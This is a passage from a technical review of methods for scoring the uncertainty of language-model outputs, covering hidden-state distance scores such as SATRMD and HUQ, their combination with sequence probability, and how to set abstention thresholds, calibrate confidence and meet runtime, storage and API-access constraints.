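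Subtracting the background distance makes the method much more reliable. On Gemma's MedQUAD answers, measured by ROUGE-L, it raises PRR from −0.357 for SATMD to 0.610 for SATRMD. HUQ doesn't fix a bad distance score. On Gemma's PubMedQA answers, also measured by ROUGE-L, SATMD alone scores −0.018, but HUQ-SATMD scores −0.527, almost the same as sequence probability's −0.526 and far worse than random.

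### How much combining adds

The fairest test of a combined score is whether it beats the better of its two parts. On Llama's MMLU answers, SATRMD+MSP does so by a wide margin, with a PRR of 0.816 against 0.504 for SATRMD and 0.405 for sequence probability. On TriviaQA, sequence probability provides nearly all the predictive power. SATRMD alone scores 0.394, and adding it to sequence probability raises the PRR only from 0.687 to 0.702. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, and a difference that small could be noise.

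Across the sixteen pairings of dataset and quality measure for Llama, SATRMD+MSP beats the better of its two components in eight and does worse in the other eight. It averages 0.411, compared with 0.389 for always choosing the better component, which would require knowing in advance which one that is. Without MMLU, the advantage of SATRMD+MSP shrinks from 0.022 to 0.003. HUQ-SATRMD averages 0.391, practically the same as always choosing the better component.

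Combining token-level distance with sequence probability is still useful because nobody knows in advance which will do better. Sequence probability is much worse than random on Llama's XSum summaries but easily beats SATRMD on TriviaQA, and the combination, SATRMD+MSP, does well on both.

Gemma's results show how much the gain depends on the model:

| Gemma 2 9B | Sequence probability | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP |
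|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.381 | 0.193 | 0.397 | 0.328 |
| PubMedQA, ROUGE-L | −0.526 | 0.541 | 0.515 | 0.576 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | −0.389 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.711 |
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.515 | 0.475 |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.772 | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.769 |

Gemma doesn't show the large gain on MMLU. Its sequence probability alone scores 0.784, and adding distance lowers the score slightly. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), which trains probes on layer features, describes the probability of the generated token as the state of the art for this kind of multiple-choice question. Llama's low score for sequence probability on MMLU may therefore be unusual, and distance may be correcting a fault that many models don't have.

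GSM8K is better evidence for combining the signals, because SATRMD+MSP outperforms both SATRMD and MSP alone on both models. The solutions are long, but their likelihoods can still differ enough to be useful. If a model gives each of 129 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of 0.27, which is far enough from zero for a regression to use.

On most other long outputs, adding sequence probability makes little difference. For Llama, it changes SATRMD's PRR by at most 0.021 on XSum, PubMedQA and MedQUAD. The largest gains over SATRMD alone, about 0.31 each, are on TriviaQA and MMLU, where answers are short. SciQ answers are also short, but SATRMD scores 0.542 with or without sequence probability, while HUQ-SATRMD reaches 0.653.

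### Leaving one dataset out

The tests so far train and evaluate each score on the same dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues also ran a harder test on Llama, training on 400 examples from each dataset but one and testing on the one left out. AlignScore was the training target throughout. The table compares the results with those from training on the test dataset.

| Test dataset | Sequence probability | HUQ-SATRMD, trained on same | HUQ-SATRMD, trained on others | SATRMD+MSP, trained on same | SATRMD+MSP, trained on others |
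|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.486 | 0.413 | 0.383 | 0.207 |
| SAMSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.297 | 0.229 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.386 | 0.293 | 0.466 | 0.304 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.506 | 0.355 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.653 | 0.644 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
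| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

HUQ-SATRMD has the best mean rank (1.71) of the eight methods in this test, followed by sequence probability (2.29) and SATRMD+MSP (3.00). SATRMD+MSP loses much of its accuracy on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, and on TruthfulQA it does much worse than sequence probability, which needs no training.

HUQ-SATRMD's lead over sequence probability comes mostly from MMLU and, to a lesser extent, SciQ. Its average PRR is 0.427, compared with 0.370 for sequence probability, but without MMLU the averages are 0.370 and 0.364. The two methods score almost the same on MedQUAD. The MMLU result is strange because HUQ-SATRMD does better there without MMLU training examples than with them.

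Part of the explanation may be that ranks limit how much damage a misleading distance can do. The experiments don't test this, but the mechanism is easy to illustrate. Suppose a regression has learned

risk = 0.5 × distance − 0.4 × probability

from datasets where the distance feature ran from 0 to 1. On a new dataset, every distance is between 3 and 8. Answer A has a distance of 6 and a probability of 0.9, and answer B has a distance of 4 and a probability of 0.1. Their predicted risks are 2.64 and 1.96, so A looks riskier despite its much higher probability. The coefficients gave the two features a reasonable balance on the old scale, but distance dominates on the new one.

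HUQ compares each distance with a stored list from the training datasets. Both 6 and 4 exceed everything on the list, so A and B get the same distance rank, and B ranks as riskier on likelihood alone. When a new dataset lies entirely outside the stored range, HUQ ranks its outputs as sequence probability does, as long as its mixing weight gives likelihood any influence. The near-identical results on MedQUAD are consistent with this. Falling back on sequence probability is safer than trusting a misleading distance, but only where sequence probability works. It would be a mistake on a dataset like XSum, where likelihood was worse than random.

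### Checking individual claims

Long answers often mix true and false claims, so a single score for the whole text is too coarse for fact-checking. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied the same method to individual claims in text from Mistral 7B Instruct. They replaced sequence probability with claim-conditioned probability, which *ChainUQ* (2026) describes as separating uncertainty about facts from variation in wording.

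| Score | AUROC for false claims | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Probability of the claim's words | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD with claim-conditioned probability, by regression | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.750 | 0.410 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that get flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve is useful when false claims are a minority.

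On its own, SATRMD is much weaker than claim-conditioned probability, but combining the two with HUQ still raises AUROC by 0.034. The gain is modest and was measured on one model, but it suggests that distance detects some false claims that a good probability measure misses.

### Labels or distance?

SATRMD+MSP and HUQ-SATRMD use graded answers, which sequence probability doesn't need. Their advantage could therefore come from the labels and not from the distances.

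SAPLMA is a partial check on this, because it also learns from graded answers and hidden states. SATRMD's average PRR is 0.057 higher than SAPLMA's on Llama, but only 0.013 higher on Gemma. Distances may summarize the hidden states better than what SAPLMA learns, but the evidence on Gemma is weak. The comparison is also uneven, since SAPLMA used only the middle layer and SATRMD used all layers.

SATRMD+MSP clearly outperforms SAPLMA, but it also uses sequence probability, which SAPLMA lacks. A test of SAPLMA with sequence probability added is missing. If that version matched SATRMD+MSP, the distances would be unnecessary on familiar tasks.

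The leave-one-out test gives distance more support. SAPLMA's PRR ranges from −0.097 to 0.241, and is close to random or worse on TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. SATRMD+MSP also does worse in this test, but its PRR stays above zero on every dataset. Sequence probability may account for much of that resilience, but the test can't confirm this because it doesn't include SATRMD alone. *HalluSAE* (2026) also reports lower scores for SAPLMA on unfamiliar data than on data like its training set.

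Token-level distances perform much worse without a trained regression. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ATRMD on six question-answering and reasoning datasets with three models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. Its AUROC for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 and averaged 0.55, compared with 0.68 for perplexity. ATRMD beat perplexity in only one of eighteen cases, by 0.01. A better layer or reference set might have improved its results, but finding one normally requires graded answers.

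Labels alone don't explain the gain either. Xu and colleagues trained a model on graded answers to adjust each of several unsupervised scores, including perplexity. Perplexity's AUROC fell in eleven of eighteen cases and rose in two. This makes sense because a single score already ranks outputs, and training can do little to improve that ranking without further information. Labels are useful when there are several signals to weigh against each other, as in SATRMD+MSP.

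On most datasets, 200 to 500 graded answers worked nearly as well as 2,000 to 5,000, with SAMSum and MedQUAD as the exceptions. On MedQUAD, GSM8K and MMLU, the combined scores beat sequence probability by a wide margin with fewer than 200 graded answers. The results for new datasets suggest that the source of those answers matters more than their number, so a few hundred from the task at hand are probably more useful than thousands from other tasks.

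### Later tests and other combinations

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) retested SATRMD+MSP on ten datasets. Its average PRR was 0.487 when the training and test data came from the same domain, and 0.279 when they didn't. The paper's own score, RAUQ, uses attention heads and needs no training. Trained detectors with attention features did better than RAUQ within a domain, but RAUQ beat every trained method on average outside it. The comparison did not include HUQ-SATRMD, which had transferred best in the earlier test. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, also reports that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector harder to move to other models and domains.

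SATRMD also depends on how the model generates text. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, revising many tokens in parallel. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested eight datasets on one of them, LLaDA-1.5:

| Score | Average PRR on LLaDA-1.5 |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.11 |
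| SATRMD | 0.19 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 |

On diffusion models, SAPLMA does much better than SATRMD, the reverse of the results on Llama. The paper's explanation is that features designed for models that write from left to right don't suit diffusion models. SAPLMA's classifier uses the hidden states directly and makes fewer assumptions about which patterns matter, so it can adapt to a different kind of model. Sequence probability also does badly, because diffusion models don't produce the left-to-right token probabilities it relies on.

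Xu and colleagues propose another way to combine distance with token probabilities. Instead of using the hidden states themselves, they describe how those states change from layer to layer. Their features measure how much a layer's feed-forward block (the part thought to store most factual knowledge) contributes to the state, how far the state rotates, and how closely it aligns with the usual direction for correct answers. The method has four steps:

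1. Compute these features for every generated token.
2. Fit one Gaussian to tokens from correct answers and another to tokens from incorrect answers.
3. Train a model to predict correctness from a token's distance to each Gaussian and its ordinary probability.
4. Combine the adjusted token probabilities into a perplexity for the whole answer.

Using two Gaussians makes the score more direct than ATRMD because it separates tokens that are merely unusual, being far from both correct and incorrect answers, from tokens close to the incorrect answers, which suggest an error. The method's AUROC ranges from 0.68 to 0.88 over the same eighteen cases and averages 0.79. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so these results don't show how well the method transfers. The tests also didn't include a version without token probability, so the contribution of combining the two signals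 remains unknown.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models such as Llama 3 70B, and Xu and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer would pose a further problem for SATRMD+MSP. The probability of a 2,000-token output would be so close to zero that the likelihood feature would be almost constant, and the average distance over those tokens would depend almost entirely on the reasoning. Scoring only the final answer might avoid both problems, but it would miss errors in the reasoning.

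## Setting the abstention threshold and running the score in practice

A score only ranks outputs. A live system has to decide whether to show each output as it comes, so it also needs a threshold. The system shows an output if its score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise.

### Reading the threshold off held-out outputs

The operator chooses the threshold on outputs that played no part in fitting the Gaussians or the regression:

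1. Generate outputs for a sample of inputs like those the system will receive.
2. Score each output and grade its quality.
3. Sort the outputs from lowest to highest score.
4. For each possible threshold, calculate the abstention rate and the average quality of the outputs that remain.
5. Pick the threshold that meets the target.

The ten summaries below have invented grades and are scored by the percentile-rank sum, which runs from 0 to 200. The last two columns give the results if the system shows the summary in that row and every summary above it.

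| Score | Quality | Average quality shown | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 45 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 75 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 105 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 120 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 135 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 20% |
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 170 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0% |

For a target average quality of 0.75, the most permissive threshold lies between 105 and 120. At 110, the system shows six summaries and withholds four. For a target abstention rate of 20%, a threshold of 140 works and gives an average quality of 0.68. The operator can fix the quality or the abstention rate, but not both. The operator can fix the abstention rate using only scores, but needs grades to know the resulting quality.

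Ten outputs are far too few to set a threshold in practice. The average over the six summaries shown has a standard error of about 0.04. With 600 summaries, it would fall to about 0.004. Picking the most permissive threshold that passes also favors thresholds that passed by luck, so it's worth checking the choice on a second held-out sample.

### Why percentile ranks need a fixed reference sample

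Suppose a summarization service ranked each output against the same day's traffic instead of a stored list. On a day when users sent only chat transcripts, the ranks would still run from 0 to 100, so the service would withhold roughly its usual share and show the rest, however bad they were.

With a stored reference sample, a score of 110 has the same meaning every day. For HUQ, Vazhentsev and colleagues take both the ranks and the thresholds from a fixed set of graded answers. The sample should include some of the unfamiliar inputs the service expects, so that their distance ranks can differ. A new version of the model requires a new sample and threshold.

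With a fixed threshold, the abstention rate varies with the inputs. Suppose the generator withholds 10% of article summaries and 70% of chat summaries, and the summaries it shows have an average quality of 0.75 for articles and 0.50 for chats.

| Inputs | Abstention rate | Average quality shown |
|---|---|---|
| 90% articles, 10% chats | 16% | 0.74 |
| 50% articles, 50% chats | 40% | 0.69 |

The system abstains much more often when chats become common, but the quality of what it shows still falls. An operator who promised 0.74 would have to lower the threshold. A jump in the abstention rate is a useful warning because operators can see it without grading any outputs. A steady rate is less informative, since two changes in the inputs can cancel out. It therefore makes sense to keep grading a small random sample of outputs, including withheld ones, because grading those is the only way to find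 out that the threshold has become too strict.

### Turning the score into an expected quality

Most users can't interpret a rank sum of 105. In their LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues propose performance-calibrated confidence, which replaces the raw score with the graded quality of calibration outputs that had similar scores.

The binned version divides the calibration set into bins by score and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence. With two summaries per bin, the ten summaries above give confidences of 0.85, 0.65, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.20. Binning can therefore change the ranking. A new summary with a score of 70 would get a confidence of 0.65, while one with a score of 100 would get 0.75, even though a higher score is supposed to mean more risk.

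The monotone version, isotonic performance-calibrated confidence, prevents this. Wherever quality rises as the score gets riskier, it averages the qualities of neighboring outputs until quality no longer rises. In the example, the two lowest scores keep their qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, the next four share 0.7, the next two share 0.45 and the last two share 0.2. The method then replaces each flat stretch with a single point at its center and joins the points with straight lines. A score of 70 now gives a confidence of 0.73, and a score of 100 gives 0.60.

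An operator can set a cutoff directly on this scale. Requiring an expected quality of at least 0.6 puts the threshold at a score of about 100. This is stricter than the threshold of 110 that gave an average quality of 0.75, because the cutoff applies to each summary, while an average lets good summaries make up for mediocre ones.

To test calibration, Vashurin and colleagues fitted each method on the combined training data from all their datasets and measured the mean squared error between confidence and AlignScore on the combined test data. Both versions had clearly lower errors than linear scaling and quantile scaling for almost all the scores they tried. Those two baselines are easy to beat because they don't use the grades. Linear scaling only stretches the scores to run from 0 to 1, and quantile scaling only turns them into percentiles.

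A score can also be well calibrated but useless for abstaining, such as one that gives every output the overall average as its confidence.

The isotonic version left the PRR of sequence probability unchanged and changed the PRR of perplexity by 0.001. Binning changed them by 0.041 and 0.016, respectively, and changed the PRR by 0.784 for a score obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is true. Such a change can be a gain, since binning can reverse a score that ranks outputs backwards, but it is hard to predict. Vashurin and colleagues recommend the isotonic version.

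### Guarantees on the error rate

Some methods choose the threshold so that the error rate comes with a statistical guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) describes their algorithm, which takes a target error rate and a confidence parameter and returns a classifier that can abstain, with a bound on its error rate. The guarantee covers only answers that are right or wrong, so a text generator would need a cutoff for acceptable output. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the hallucination rate of a language model. Their method abstained much less often than log-probability baselines on a dataset with long responses, and performed about as well as they did on TriviaQA.

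The technique behind conformal abstention is conformal risk control. With n calibration examples, it allows any threshold for which

(errors among the outputs shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target error rate

Suppose each of the ten summaries counts as an error if its quality is below 0.65. For a target of 20%, the rule allows one error, so the system can show the first six summaries. For a target of 5%, it would have to abstain on everything, because even with no errors the left side is 1/11, or 9%. That target requires at least 19 examples. The rule also counts abstentions as correct, so it limits the error rate over all inputs. Here that rate is one in ten, or 10%, but among the summaries that users see it is one in six, or 17%.

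All these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by drawing its calibration pairs from the true data distribution. If chats make up a tenth of the calibration set but half of live traffic, the bound no longer holds. Hidden-state distance can reveal such a shift, but it can't restore the guarantee, because the calibration set doesn't show how often the model fails on the new inputs. The guarantee is therefore weakest on unfamiliar inputs, which are the main reason to use distance.

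### Running time and storage

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much time each method adds to generation with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over their test sets. The sampling methods generated five answers for each input.

| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.04% |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 7.6% |
| Word overlap between samples | 315% |
| Semantic entropy | 350% |
| SAR | 700% |

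For an answer that takes two seconds to generate, HUQ-SATRMD adds about a tenth of a second, while SAR adds 14 seconds. The difference in runtime between HUQ-SATRMD and SATRMD+MSP is probably noise, because both calculate the same distances and the remaining computation is trivial.

Storage is a bigger concern for the token-level methods. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A covariance matrix therefore has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, which take up about 67 MB as 32-bit numbers.

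| What the system stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One covariance matrix | 67 MB |
| Covariance matrices for 32 layers | 2.1 GB |
| The same, with background matrices for RMD | 4.3 GB |
| 10,000 text vectors for nearest-neighbor search, one layer | 164 MB |
| 50,000 token vectors, one layer | 819 MB |
| 50,000 token vectors, 32 layers | 26 GB |

The model's weights take about 16 GB at 16 bits each, so a full set of matrices for RMD adds roughly a quarter to that. The matrices are symmetric, so storing half of each would cut their total to about 2.1 GB. A score that uses only the last layer needs one matrix, or two if it also uses a background.

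Nearest-neighbor search takes less space than a covariance matrix only if there are fewer reference vectors than dimensions in each vector, here 4,096. Its storage grows with every reference text added, while a covariance matrix stays the same size. An exact search also has to compare each new vector with every stored one. Compressing the vectors or using approximate search reduces storage or computation but may reduce accuracy.

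### Access to the model, and what commercial services provide

A combined score requires hidden states, token probabilities and reference texts that represent the expected inputs. Anyone running a model with public weights can get the first two directly, but customers of a commercial service depend on what its interface returns.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main text endpoint, listed log-probabilities for the output text but no hidden states among the extra data a customer could request as of September 2026. A customer can therefore compute likelihood but not hidden-state distance. The endpoint offers the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so a customer can score the visible answer but not the reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning has already reached a wrong answer, the model may give that answer a high probability when it writes it out.

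Developers also report that log-probabilities are sometimes unavailable in practice. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes getting them from those models with reasoning turned off, but getting an empty list after requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that support differed between models of the same series. These are users' tests and may be out of date, but they are a good reason to test the exact model and settings before building a system around perplexity.

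Anthropic and Google both let developers call their models through OpenAI's software library. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and allows only one answer per request. Most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a program has to check that the probabilities arrived. Anthropic intends this route mainly for testing and recommends its native interface for full features. For Google's Gemini models, an undated forum reply, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, reports that the compatible route did not yet support log-probabilities. Neither page establishes whether the companies' native interfaces return them.

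The scores that remain possible depend on the level of access:

| Access | Scores it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement among samples; confidence the model gives when asked |
| Text and token probabilities | Also sequence probability, perplexity, length correction and CoCoA |
| Hidden states as well | Also MD, RMD, nearest-neighbor distance, SATRMD and HUQ |

Text alone can still support a decent score. Vashurin and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o-mini using only its text. Averaged over CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, the best scores based on agreement among samples had a PRR of 0.42. Having the model reason about the question and then give its confidence in a second turn reached 0.40. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, asking for confidence reached up to 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best agreement score. Asking in a second turn also usually takes less compute than sampling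 several answers.

A customer who can't access the commercial model's hidden states could also run the texts through a separate open model and measure distance there. This would show whether an input resembles the reference texts, but not how the commercial model processed it. The experiments on combined scores all computed distance from the generator's own hidden states, so they didn't test how well this substitute works.
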